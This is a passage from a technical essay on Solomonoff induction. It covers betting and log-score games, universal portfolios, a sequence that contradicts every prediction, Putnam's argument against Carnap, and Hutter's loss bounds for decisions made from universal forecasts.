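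In the second game, a player can avoid the risky draw by dividing the first dollar among the strategies according to their weights, as M does. A strategy that starts with a tenth of a dollar and stakes the same shares of its capital always has a tenth of what it would have had starting with a full dollar. The player's total is therefore certain to be w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + ….

Drawing a strategy at random might still have some advantage over dividing the money among strategies. Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Steifer (2021), in *Probabilistic vs deterministic gamblers*, compare computable bettors who may use random bits with those who may not. If, for almost every draw of the random bits, a bettor's stakes are defined on every string, then its capital averaged over the draws is a computable martingale. On a sequence where that average stays bounded, the bettor's capital has probability zero of growing to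 infinity, because any positive probability of this would make the average unbounded.

The result changes if some draws produce a program that never outputs its stake, because no program can then compute the average by waiting for every output. Bienvenu and colleagues construct a sequence on which every computable deterministic bettor fails but a randomised one has a positive probability of growing its capital without bound. Computable randomised bettors have no such advantage over M, because on any sequence where M's capital stays bounded, their capital also stays bounded with probability 1.

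### Universal portfolios

Investors can divide their money in the same way. An investor who splits it equally among 1,024 strategies always has at least 1/1,024 of the wealth that putting it all in the best strategy would have produced. That is a loss of at most 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per day over 1,000 days. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) calls this almost trivial and presents the work of the information theorist Thomas Cover as a harder version of it.

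*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1991) compares its strategy with all constant rebalanced portfolios, which restore the same division of wealth among the stocks every day. Such a portfolio can beat every stock in it. If a stock alternately doubles and halves, neither holding it nor holding cash earns anything in the long run. An investor who returns to half stock and half cash each day multiplies the capital by 1.5 and then by 0.75, a gain of 12.5% every two days.

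Cover's method spreads the initial capital evenly over the infinitely many ways to divide wealth between two stocks, as if each had its own manager. The investor's wealth is the average of the managers' wealth. Cover proves that with two stocks this is typically within a factor of C/√n of what the best manager earns in n days, where C depends on how volatile the stocks are. Each further stock adds another factor of about 1/√n. The proof makes no statistical assumptions about the market and holds even if it crashes. *Universal Portfolios with Side Information* (Cover and Ordentlich, 1996) later gave an explicit bound for every sequence, with a shortfall in the growth rate of order log(n + 1)/n.

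Betting on bits is the special case in which one of two stocks doubles each day and the other becomes worthless. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) points out that Cover's method then gives the same stakes as Laplace's rule of succession. On every sequence of n bits, a bettor using these stakes ends with at least 1/(n + 1) of the capital that the best constant forecast would have produced. This guaranteed fraction shrinks as n grows because no single constant forecast receives a positive share of the initial capital. M gives each computable forecast a positive weight, so its guaranteed fraction relative to any one of them does not depend on n.

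Bounds on log loss in forecasting also apply to investing in stocks. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) reviews a lemma showing that choosing portfolios is no harder than the corresponding forecasting problem. An investor's total return is the product of the daily returns, which expands into a sum over all lists that name one stock per day. Each list contributes the return from holding its stocks in turn, multiplied by the probability that the investor's forecaster gives the list. If one forecaster gives every list at least w times the probability that another does, an investor using the first will have at least w times the wealth of an investor using the second.

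According to *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, Vladimir Vovk and Chris Watkins proved in 1998 that Cover's method is an instance of Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm. This algorithm multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(−loss) after each round. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the factor by which the strategy's money grew, the weights are the managers' capitals. Other losses give other ways of combining strategies.

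### Betting against the forecaster

So far the odds have been even, whatever M forecasts. Suppose the odds instead follow M's forecasts, so that a dollar bet on a bit to which M assigns probability 1/4 returns 4 dollars if that bit occurs. A rival that divides its capital according to its own forecast ν then turns one dollar into at most ν(x)/M(x) dollars, which dominance limits to 1/w, where w is the weight of ν in M. For example, a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ can turn one dollar into at most about a million dollars.

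*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar requirement to define good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reasoner's probabilities are prices, and a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a trader's holdings have a range of possible values consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

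For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 dollars and afterwards gains 50 cents per day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues require that the market not be exploited by any trader whose strategy a program can generate in polynomial time, and they give an algorithm that meets this requirement. Unlike M, the algorithm can be computable because it only has to withstand traders that use much less computing time than it does.

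*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the idea to sequences of observations. A forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence, the gambler can make an unlimited profit only by risking unlimited losses. For any countable list of gamblers, some forecaster dominates all of them.

The proof first deals with one gambler, whose bets must vary continuously with the forecast. If the gambler bets on 1 when the forecast is low and on 0 when it is high, the gambler bets on neither at some forecast in between, and the forecaster chooses that forecast. If the gambler bets on 1 whatever the forecast, the forecaster forecasts a 1 with probability 1, which leaves nothing to win. Kosoy then gives every gambler a finite budget and combines them into one. The combined gambler makes no profit and each member's losses are limited, so no member can profit without limit.

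Kosoy uses these gamblers to learn patterns that cover only part of a sequence. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits are arbitrary. A gambler who bets on the repetitions would get rich if the forecaster kept underestimating their probability, so the forecaster's probability for a repetition must approach 1. The forecaster can learn this without a good model of the other bits.

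Both definitions apply only to gamblers with limited losses, for the same reason that Slepnev's game forbids debt. A gambler with unlimited credit could profit even from fair odds by doubling the stakes.

### When stakes have a minimum

The argument for dividing capital assumes that money is infinitely divisible, but casinos have a minimum bet. *How to gamble against all odds* argues more generally that a gambler's ability to profit from predictions depends on the available wagers as well as on recognising patterns.

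In *Effective Martingales with Restricted Wagers*, Peretz (2013) gives the example of a casino that wants one gambler to win and all others to lose. The favoured gambler starts with two cents and always stakes half of the fractional part of her capital on heads, so she never risks a whole dollar once she has it. Ten heads in a row turn her two cents into $1.15. The other gamblers form an infinite list and may stake only whole dollars.

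The casino deals with the other gamblers one at a time. For the first, it finds a string of tosses that brings his capital to the lowest value he can ever reach. Such a string exists because whole-dollar amounts cannot keep falling without going below zero. After that string he can never bet again, since a loss would take him below his minimum. The casino then adds enough heads for the favoured gambler to gain another dollar, and moves on to the next person on the list. The favoured gambler gets arbitrarily rich, while each of the others eventually stops betting.

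The same argument rules out a universal deterministic bettor in the whole-dollar game. For any candidate, computable or not, there is a string σ that brings it to its lowest capital. A computable rival can wait until σ ends and then bet a dollar on 1 in every round. If only 1s follow σ, the rival's capital grows without limit while the candidate's never changes, so no constant factor bounds the ratio between them. Peretz notes that the stopping argument also works if gamblers can bet fractional amounts, as long as each bet is at least one dollar. The argument does not apply to M in Slepnev's game because M can keep making smaller and smaller bets.

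The effect of restricting a player to even rounds or to odd rounds depends on whether strategies must be computable or only lower semicomputable. A computable bettor can split its strategy into two, one that bets only in even rounds and one that bets only in odd rounds. If all three strategies start with one dollar, the original's capital is the product of the other two capitals, so if the original gets arbitrarily rich, at least one of the two does as well. Muchnik proves that this fails for lower semicomputable supermartingales, because on some sequences one of them grows without limit while none that bets only in even rounds or only in odd rounds does. The splitting argument requires copying the proportions in which the original divides its money, and those proportions cannot in general be approximated from below.

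Slepnev's random draw still works with a one-dollar minimum, because the chosen strategy receives the whole dollar. The player's expected capital is at least w times that of any computable whole-dollar rival, even though no deterministic player can guarantee such a factor.

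## Calling the next bit for a dollar

In Slepnev's third game, the player wins a dollar for each correct call and loses a dollar for each wrong one. The Solomonoff player calls whichever bit has the higher probability under M, or 0 if there is a tie. On the contradicting sequence every call is wrong, so after n rounds the player has lost n dollars.

We can define the sequence one bit at a time by making each bit the opposite of the player's call. M determines the first call before any bit has appeared and each later call from the earlier bits alone, so the definition isn't circular.

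Laplace's rule of succession is easier to follow than M because we can compute it. Before the first bit, the rule gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. Its player breaks the tie by calling 0, and the first bit is 1. The forecast for a 1 is now 2/3, so the player calls 1, and the second bit is 0. With one 1 in two bits, the forecast returns to 1/2 and the cycle repeats. The contradicting sequence for Laplace's rule is therefore 101010…, and a rival who alternates, starting with 1, wins a dollar in every round.

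M's own contradicting sequence is not computable, so no computable rival can do the same against M.

### Always calling 0, and choosing the wrong door

In the version Dai proposed in June 2009, the rival calls 0 in every round. Someone with a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine powerful enough to compute M, works out each of the Solomonoff player's calls and sets the next bit to the opposite. The Solomonoff player is always wrong, so the rival's lead in right calls equals the number of 0s in the sequence.

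Dai thought it intuitively obvious that this number is infinite and offered to prove it. For a proof by contradiction, suppose the 0s stopped at some point and only 1s followed. A program could print such a sequence, so M's forecast for a 1 would approach certainty and the player would call 1. The next bit would then be a 0, which contradicts the assumption.

Yudkowsky replied by recasting the game as a choice between two doors, with a lady behind one and a tiger behind the other. The environment always puts the tiger behind the door that the player is about to open. Any other rule, even always opening the door on the right, then does better than the player's unless it makes exactly the same choices.

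Yudkowsky did not think this made M's forecasts bad. He expected them to move ever closer to 50%, so that M would lose only a finite amount of log score to someone who treated the doors as a fair coin. He was right, though he gave no proof in the thread.

### The same sequence under log loss

M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, so the smaller of them is at most 1/2. On the contradicting sequence, the bit that occurs is always the one with the smaller forecast, so M's log loss is at least 1 bit in every round.

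The mixture also contains the fair coin, the forecaster that gives every bit probability 1/2 and loses exactly n bits in n rounds. If the fair coin has weight w, the bound from the log-score game gives

n ≤ M's total log loss ≤ n + log₂(1/w).

Suppose again that this weight is 2⁻¹⁰. M loses between 1,000 and 1,010 bits in the first 1,000 rounds, and between 1,000,000 and 1,000,010 bits in the first million. With the same forecasts, the player loses 1,000 dollars in the first 1,000 rounds and 1,000,000 dollars in the first million.

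These limits force the forecasts towards 1/2. Let M's forecast for the bit that occurs be 1/2 − d, where d differs from round to round. The loss in that round is

−log₂(1/2 − d) = 1 − log₂(1 − 2d) ≥ 1 + 2d/ln 2 ≈ 1 + 2.89d.

The excess over 1 bit per round totals at most 10 bits, so the values of d over the infinite game add up to at most 10/2.89, or about 3.5. M's forecast for the actual bit can therefore fall below 0.49 in fewer than 350 rounds, and below 0.499 in fewer than 3,500. The forecast for the other bit is also within d of 1/2, because it is at least as large as the first forecast and the two add up to at most 1.

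M's calls on this sequence stay wrong, however long the run of errors, because the mixture contains no forecaster that reverses them. Such a forecaster would predict the sequence with certainty.

### A random sequence that involves no chance

Multiplying forecasts of at most 1/2 gives M(x) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, where x is the first n bits of the contradicting sequence. The supermartingale 2ⁿM(x) from the betting game therefore never rises above one dollar, which makes the sequence random for a fair coin. The Levin–Schnorr theorem extends this test to other sources. As *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) states Levin's criterion, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source μ exactly when some constant c satisfies

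M(x) ≤ c × μ(x)

for every initial string x. For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2⁻ⁿ, and on the contradicting sequence c can be 1.

"Random" here describes the finished sequence, regardless of how it was produced. The definition of M determines every bit of the contradicting sequence, yet the sequence passes every test a program could use to distinguish it from fair coin tosses.

The log-loss calculation proves that M's forecasts approach 1/2. It uses the fact that in every round M assigns probability at most 1/2 to the bit that occurs. Randomness alone would not have been enough for the proof, because *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* constructs a universal semimeasure whose forecasts fail to approach the true probabilities on a certain random sequence.

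M's forecasts still don't match the observed frequencies on the contradicting sequence. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, calls a forecaster optimal for a sequence if no forecaster in M's mixture can beat its log loss on that sequence by more than a constant. Schubert showed that if a computable forecaster is optimal, its probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. When it gives a 1 a probability of 70%, a 1 follows about 70% of the time. The fair coin is optimal for the contradicting sequence, and half of the bits are 1s. But in the rounds where M gives a 1 a slightly higher probability than a 0, the bit is always a 0. Schubert's result doesn't extend to M, and no computable forecaster could pick out these rounds.

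### What the rivals earn

Slepnev suggested that a human could beat M in this game by always calling 0 or always calling 1. He thought at least one of these players would probably stay out of debt, because whenever one loses money the other gains it. Their profits do add up to zero, so at any given moment at least one of them is not in debt, but which one can change during the game.

On a random sequence, the profit of a player who always calls 1 behaves like the running total of fair coin tosses and crosses zero infinitely often. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which holds for every Martin-Löf random sequence, the profit keeps returning to gains of about √(2n ln ln n) dollars and to losses of the same size. Around the millionth round, these gains and losses are about 2,300 dollars, while the Solomonoff player has lost a million dollars.

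No computable player can even keep its debts below a fixed limit on this sequence. If a fair coin produces the bits, a player who must stake a dollar every round will, with probability 1, be more than 100 dollars in debt at some point. A program can detect when this happens, so a sequence on which it never happened would fail a test of randomness. The contradicting sequence passes all such tests. The same argument works for a limit of a million dollars. The correct version of Slepnev's claim is that a constant caller roughly breaks even, meaning its net gain or loss is small compared with n.

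A steady profit is also impossible for any computable rival. Suppose a rival got 51% of its calls right and earned an average of 2 cents a round. We could build a forecaster that always assigns probability 0.51 to the bit the rival calls. It would lose 0.971 bits when the call is right and 1.029 bits when it is wrong, so its average loss would be about 0.0003 bits per round lower than the fair coin's. If the forecaster's weight were 2⁻³⁰, its total loss would be more than 30 bits below the fair coin's after about 104,000 rounds, and M's regret would then exceed the bound.

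The same calculation works for any rate of profit, however small. To limit the rival's winnings over a million rounds, we can use a forecaster that assigns each call probability 0.505. If this forecaster has weight 2⁻³⁰, the rival can be at most about 7,100 dollars ahead at the end.

Some rival program contains the first 1,000 bits of the sequence and wins 1,000 dollars by predicting them. But any forecaster that gives those bits probability 1 has a weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because M gives the whole string no more probability than that. The stored bits run out after round 1,000, and a rival that also wins the next 1,000 rounds needs a description roughly twice as long.

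The gap of about a dollar per round between M and a constant caller is thus due entirely to M. The constant caller has no insight into the sequence. It wins because its calls don't depend on M's forecasts, while the bits depend on them in the worst possible way for M.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The construction comes from Putnam's 1963 attack on Carnap, who wanted to define a degree of confirmation, a number that measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam thought the aim of Carnap's programme was a universal learning machine, and offered a proof that no such machine could exist.

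Putnam set two conditions, which Sterkenburg restates. In terms of bits, they are:

- If the sequence follows a computable pattern, the probability that the next bit continues the pattern must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there.
- A program must be able to work out how many more bits in line with the pattern it would take to push that probability above 0.5.

No method meets both conditions. We can start with the pattern of all 0s and use the second condition to calculate how many 0s it takes before the method gives another 0 a probability above 0.5. We write down that many 0s, followed by a 1. We then calculate how many more 0s it takes before the method again gives another 0 a probability above 0.5, write those down, add another 1, and continue forever. A program can print this sequence, so it follows a computable pattern. Yet before each added 1, the method gives the wrong bit a probability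 above 0.5, which violates the first condition.

Putnam's second condition is weaker than requiring the method to be computable. If the method is computable, the program can output the opposite of its prediction in every round. Sterkenburg and others now present the argument in this simpler form.

Carnap answered that his published methods did not assume that observations are ordered, so an argument about positions in a sequence didn't apply to them. He also denied that a method must detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap wanted to admit only laws of finite span, in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, so any adequate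 reconstruction of those methods had to be able to do so too.

Putnam also believed that the defect was peculiar to methods based on probabilities. As an alternative, he described a scientist who goes down a list of hypotheses and always uses the first one consistent with the data. This scientist will eventually settle on the true computable hypothesis, if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, objects that this success depends entirely on the list. No program can list every computable hypothesis and nothing else, so the list either omits some of them or comes from an uncomputable source. A mixture of forecasters does equally well with the same list. This objection seems decisive, since the proof uses probabilities only to determine which bit the method favours.

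M meets the first condition and fails the second. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's long runs to show that M's forecasts cannot even be approximated from below. If they could, a program could extend a run of 1s until it confirmed that M gives another 1 a probability above 0.5. It would then add a 0 and start the next run. M's forecasts would keep going wrong on a computable sequence, which is impossible because they converge on every such sequence.

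Putnam's sequence is computable, unlike M's contradicting sequence. A player who loses every round loses the same number of dollars either way, but computability greatly affects what a rival can do. The table compares Laplace's rule, which is computable, with M, each on its own contradicting sequence. The fair coin again has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ in M.

| | Laplace's rule | M |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars after 1,000 rounds | −1,000 | −1,000 |
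| Log loss after 1,000 rounds | about 1,004.7 bits | 1,000 to 1,010 bits |
| Best long-run profit of a computable rival | 1 dollar per round | 0 dollars per round |
| Regret in log loss against a computable rival | can grow by 1 bit per round | bounded for each rival |

Anyone who tried to play by M would end up in the middle column. Sterkenburg points out that a person approximating M must at some point stop refining the approximation and make a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that every computable predictor is wrong on every bit of some computable sequence whose shortest description is at most a constant longer than the predictor's. A rival who has that description gains two dollars on the predictor in every round.

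### Whether the game is a fair test

For every deterministic player, some sequence of bits makes every call wrong, so the game gives no reason to prefer another deterministic player to M. Over ten rounds there are 1,024 possible strings of bits. Any deterministic player gets all ten calls wrong on exactly one of them, nine wrong on ten, and five wrong on 252. These numbers are the same for M, for Laplace's rule and for the player who always calls 0. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the all-wrong string to show that any deterministic predictor, including the universal one, may make n errors if the sequence could be any of the 2ⁿ strings of length n.

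The log-score game is more selective, because it favours M over any predictor that some computable forecaster can outscore without limit. It therefore looks like evidence for M, whereas the third game is not evidence for any predictor. Slepnev was unconvinced, and asked why the third game could not be a strong argument against M if the log-score game is a strong argument for it. It is easy to invent games that suit one method or another, and nobody had shown that the log score is typical of the games we have to play.

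Each side has a point, but about a different claim. The third game refutes the claim that M does about as well as any computable rival whatever the payoff, but it doesn't show that some other deterministic player is better than M. No deterministic player could satisfy that claim even against just two rivals, one who always calls 0 and one who always calls 1. On the sequence that contradicts the player's every call, the player is down n dollars after n rounds, while at least one of the two rivals is not in debt and so leads by at least n dollars.

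Another complaint is that the game magnifies tiny errors. If M gives the likelier bit a probability of 1/2 + d, a player who believes this forecast expects to win 2d dollars by calling that bit. If the fair coin has weight 2⁻¹⁰, these expected winnings add up to less than 7 dollars over the whole infinite game. The player thinks the game is almost worthless but still has to bet a dollar on every round. In the log-score game, a player can instead forecast a probability close to 1/2, and in the betting game, a player can stake a tiny share of the capital.

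The size of the error hardly matters. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a mixture that forecasts 1/2 in every round. A player who follows it must still call a bit, and the forecast gives no reason not to call 0 every time. On a sequence of 1s this player loses every round, while the mixture's log loss is the same as a fair coin's.

If players could sit out rounds, a Solomonoff player could avoid most of its losses on the contradicting sequence. If it called a bit only when that bit's probability was above 0.51, it would make fewer than 350 calls in the entire game and lose less than $350. But it would also earn nothing from a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time, while a player who always called heads would earn an average of a cent a round.

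However, real decisions often don't allow sitting out. Someone who has to leave through one of Yudkowsky's two doors can't commit only a tenth of a percent to a door, so knowing that the odds are nearly even doesn't help them. The third game also forces a full choice, which makes it a poor test of beliefs but a reasonable test of a rule for acting on them.

Yudkowsky wanted to separate beliefs from decisions and judge beliefs first. He argued to Dai that in situations that are not "devilish", a proof that errors of belief are bounded should generally carry over to errors of decision. He suspected that Dai was assuming an opponent strictly more intelligent than the player, the same kind of reasoning that leads people to adopt randomised algorithms. He asked whether an endless series of bad bets could arise in a more natural case, and Dai tried to supply one with his busy beaver bets.

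The contradicting sequence shows how good forecasts can lead to bad decisions. M's log loss on it exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most a constant. This bound limits how far M's forecasts can be from 1/2, but not how often they are on the wrong side of it, and the dollar payoff depends only on the side.

Slepnev agreed that the sequence is hostile but didn't think this excused the result. He observed that people who analyse algorithms don't exempt hostile inputs, but report both worst-case and average performance. The third game settles the worst case. An average requires a probability distribution over all sequences, including uncomputable ones, and Dai's argument from Berry's paradox suggests that no fully general distribution exists. A fair coin is one simple choice, but every deterministic player breaks even on average under it, so it can't be used to rank them.

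## Bounded payoffs when the source is computable

If a computable source generates the bits, a player who acts on M's forecasts earns nearly as much per round, on average and in the long run, as one who knows the source exactly. This holds in any game with bounded payoffs.

### Two dice and a hidden rule

Marcus Hutter illustrates this with a dice game in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses which die to throw by a fixed computable rule, for example throwing the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is a 7. In each round the player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if that colour comes up.

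A player who knows the rule always bets on the colour with four faces and wins two-thirds of the time. The average profit is 2/3 × 5 − 3 = 1/3 of a dollar per round. A player who bets at random loses an average of 50 cents per round.

The Solomonoff player has to learn the rule from the throws, and bets on whichever colour has the higher probability under M. It breaks even if 60% of its bets are right, which means being wrong in 2n/5 of n rounds. The informed player is wrong in n/3 of them on average. The Solomonoff player therefore makes a profit in expectation if it makes, on average, fewer than n/15 more errors than the informed player.

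Hutter's general theorem limits the expected number of extra errors to

D + √(4LD + D²).

Here L is the informed player's expected number of errors, n/3, and D is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source, including both dice and the rule. Setting this limit below n/15 and solving for n gives n > 330D. The Solomonoff player is thus sure to be ahead in expectation after

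330 × ln 2 × K rounds,

which is about 4,600 rounds if K is 20 bits. Hutter also gives a simpler formula with a factor of 900 instead of 330, which puts the threshold at about 12,500 rounds.

The informed player has an expected profit of about $1,500 by round 4,600, so the delay is expensive, but it matters less over more rounds. With the same K, the bound guarantees the Solomonoff player an average of at least 11 cents per round over 10,000 rounds, 26 cents over 100,000 and 31 cents over a million.

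Hutter attributes the size of the threshold to noise. The results of single bets differ by $5, while the advantage to be learned is only a third of a dollar per round, so averaging out the noise takes on the order of 15² = 225 rounds for each bit of the rule. He admits that this explanation is not rigorous.

### The general bound

In the dice game, the loss is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. Hutter's theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, and the player's actions need not be guesses. In one of his examples, the next outcome is sun or rain, and the player chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses.

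| Loss | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses. The umbrella is better when p exceeds 1/8. A player who trusts M therefore takes the umbrella when M's forecast for rain is 20%, even though sun is more likely.

The theorem compares the player who always chooses the action with the least expected loss under M's forecasts with an informed player who does the same under the true probabilities. If L is the informed player's expected total loss, then

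expected regret ≤ 2D + 2√(LD), with D ≤ K ln 2.

D is M's expected log-loss regret against the source, measured with natural logarithms, so 20 bits is about 13.9 nats. The formula in the dice game is a slightly sharper version of the same bound.

For K = 20, the regret is at most about 102 if the informed player loses 100, and about 770 if the informed player loses 10,000. As a share of the informed player's loss, the bound falls from 102% to less than 8%.

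The informed player picks the best action in every round, so no strategy has a lower expected loss. The bound therefore also holds against uncomputable rivals, including those with a halting oracle. In this respect it is stronger than the log-score guarantee, which covers only rivals in the mixture.

Hutter (2001) points out in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* that the loss function can change from round to round and depend on earlier bits. The loss can also have any bounded range, since we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. But the player's actions must not influence the source.

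### From good forecasts to good decisions

The proof starts from the log-score game. Dominance limits M's regret against the source to K bits on every sequence. When the source generates the bits, the expected regret in a round is the relative entropy d between the true probabilities and M's forecasts, so the expected sum of d over the whole game is at most K bits, or K ln 2 nats.

When the relative entropy d is small, M's forecasts are close to the true probabilities. The gap between M's forecast for a 0 and its true probability, plus the corresponding gap for a 1, is at most √(2d). For example, if d is 0.02, the two gaps add up to at most 0.2, so each forecast is within 0.1 of the true probability.

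A forecast close to the truth can still lead to the wrong action, but the extra expected loss is then small. Suppose the true probability of rain is 20% and M's forecast is 10%. The Solomonoff player wears sunglasses and has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for taking the umbrella. The difference is 0.06, well below the total gap of 0.2 between the forecast and the true probabilities (0.1 for rain plus 0.1 for no rain).

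Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a short proof that the extra expected loss from using M never exceeds the total gap between M's forecasts and the true probabilities. Under M's forecasts, the chosen action has an expected loss no higher than that of the informed player's action. Replacing the forecasts with the true probabilities changes the difference between the two expected losses by at most the total gap, because each loss lies between 0 and 1.

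If we add up these costs over n rounds, we get a bound of √(2nD), which Neri Merhav and Meir Feder published in 1998. It grows with the number of rounds even if the informed player never loses anything. Hutter improves on it with an inequality that holds in every round and for every positive number A:

Solomonoff player's expected loss ≤ (1 + A) × informed player's expected loss + (2 + 1/A) × d.

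Adding this up over all rounds gives the bound L + AL + 2D + D/A. Setting A = √(D/L) gives L + 2D + 2√(LD), the bound in the theorem. The inequality is harder to prove. Hutter reduces the case of many possible outcomes to the case of two, then checks that the difference between the two sides is never negative.

These bounds are on averages, but M's forecasts are also very unlikely to stray much further from the truth than the average suggests. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) measures the gap in each round as the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. The total over the whole game exceeds K ln 2 + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For K = 20, the total has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 24.

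M is a semimeasure, so to apply the theorem we rescale its forecasts to add up to 1, as before. This multiplies the expected loss of every action by the same factor, so the player's choices stay the same, and the bound on D still holds. However, *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that the bounds do not carry over when the source is itself a semimeasure, such as one that might stop producing bits.

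### Sources without noise

If the source is a single computable sequence and a correct prediction incurs no loss, the informed player has no loss, so L = 0. By the general bound, the Solomonoff player then makes at most 2K ln 2 errors over the infinite game, or about 28 for K = 20.

Hutter also gives a simpler argument that lowers the limit to K errors, which is 20 here. Whenever M predicts a bit wrongly, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss in that round is at least 1 bit. Its total log loss on this sequence is at most 20 bits, so it makes at most 20 errors. In the dollar game, a rival who knows the sequence can therefore get at most $40 ahead.

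If the mixture contains 2²⁰ equally weighted sequences, one for each string of 20 opening bits, no deterministic player can guarantee fewer than 20 errors, because one of those strings makes all 20 of the player's predictions wrong.

### Whether another player could do better

With noisy sources, the regret can grow like the square root of L. Hutter's example uses two coins, one that produces a 1 with probability 0.55 and one with probability 0.45. A source specifies which coin to toss in each of 100 rounds, and the mixture gives all 2¹⁰⁰ sources equal weight. Past tosses carry no information about later ones, so the mixture always forecasts 1/2. If the player using the mixture breaks ties by calling 0 and the source always uses the first coin, that player makes 55 errors on average and the informed player makes 45. The difference of 10 errors is exactly the limit set by the sharpest version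 of Hutter's bound for errors, which uses squared gaps instead of D.

Other players have the same problem. Every player averages 50 errors over all the lists, so each makes at least 50 on some list, which is 5 more than the informed player makes. Hutter did not know whether a better player could remove the remaining factor of two.

The bound can be very loose when the true probabilities stay away from 1/2, as they do in the dice game. Hutter proves that the total regret in calls is then finite. The Solomonoff player bets on the wrong colour only if M's forecast is off by at least 1/6. For K = 20, the squared errors of M's forecasts for one colour add up to at most about 7 in expectation, so the expected number of wrong bets is at most about 250. Each one costs $1.67 in expected profit, for a total of at most about $420. The Solomonoff player is therefore ahead in expectation after about 1,250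 rounds, much sooner than the general formula guarantees.

Hutter also proves that the mixture's player is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other player does at least as well under every source in the mixture and strictly better under one. By construction, the mixture's player minimises the average of the expected losses under all the sources, weighted as in the mixture. A player who did better under one source and no worse under any other would have a lower average, which is impossible.

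Another player can still do better under some sources by doing worse under others, but the weights limit how much. A player that accepts one extra unit of loss under a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰ can reduce its loss under a source of weight 2⁻²⁰ by at most 1,024 units. If it accepts the extra unit under the second source instead, it can reduce its loss under the first by at most about a thousandth of a unit.

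Pareto-optimality is a weak recommendation for M, because every mixture that gives positive weight to all the same sources is Pareto-optimal too. Hutter calls the property a minimal demand. He argues separately for weights of 2⁻ᴷ, which give the best bounds, up to a constant, among all weightings that a short program can approximate from below. But he concedes that in this argument he partly assumes the preference for simplicity he is trying to justify.

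### Where the proof needs the source

Hutter's proof uses the source both as the forecaster whose weight bounds M's regret in log loss and as the process that generates the bits. The log-loss proof requires only that the forecaster be in the mixture, and it holds for any sequence of bits.

The source that produces M's contradicting sequence with certainty is not in the mixture. M gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so D grows by at least ln 2, or about 0.69, in every round. After n rounds, 2D is at least about 1.39n, which is useless as a limit because no predictor can lose more than n in n rounds.

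The fair coin is in the mixture, and M's forecasts stay close to it. If we take it as the source instead, the theorem bounds the average loss over all the sequences the coin might produce, not the loss on the contradicting sequence alone. Suppose M gives a 1 a probability of 0.501. Predicting 1 is no worse than predicting 0 when the next bit is a fair coin toss, but on the contradicting sequence the next bit is certain to be 0, so predicting 1 loses a full unit.

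Hutter acknowledges this limitation and contrasts his bounds with those for prediction with expert advice, which hold on every sequence.

### How much the assumption excludes

Hutter considers the assumption very weak, because all valid physical theories are computable to any desired accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that it is still a restriction, and a hard one to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

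The theorem still holds for a source outside the mixture, with a constant added to D, if some source in the mixture stays within a fixed relative entropy of it. If the source is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, the bias can be estimated only to within about 1/√n after n tosses, and describing a number that precisely takes about ½ log₂ n bits. D therefore grows only like ½ ln n, which adds about 7 over a million rounds, and the average regret per round still tends to zero.

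If we rescale M's forecasts to add up to 1, M also learns every computable pattern in part of a sequence, even when the rest follows no computable rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites this result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which also shows that M can miss even a simple pattern without the rescaling.

Dai looked for an uncomputable source that would hurt M without being designed to do so. He kept the payoffs of his busy beaver bets but placed the 0s differently. The gaps between 0s are now at most about 2¹⁰¹ rounds, but each 0 comes at a position that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the positions of the earlier 0s. Dai argued that the Solomonoff player would keep betting on 0 at positions with shorter descriptions and would always be wrong. These mistakes continue forever without becoming ever rarer, but each costs only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars, so the average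 cost per round is negligible.

### Whether hostile sources are rare

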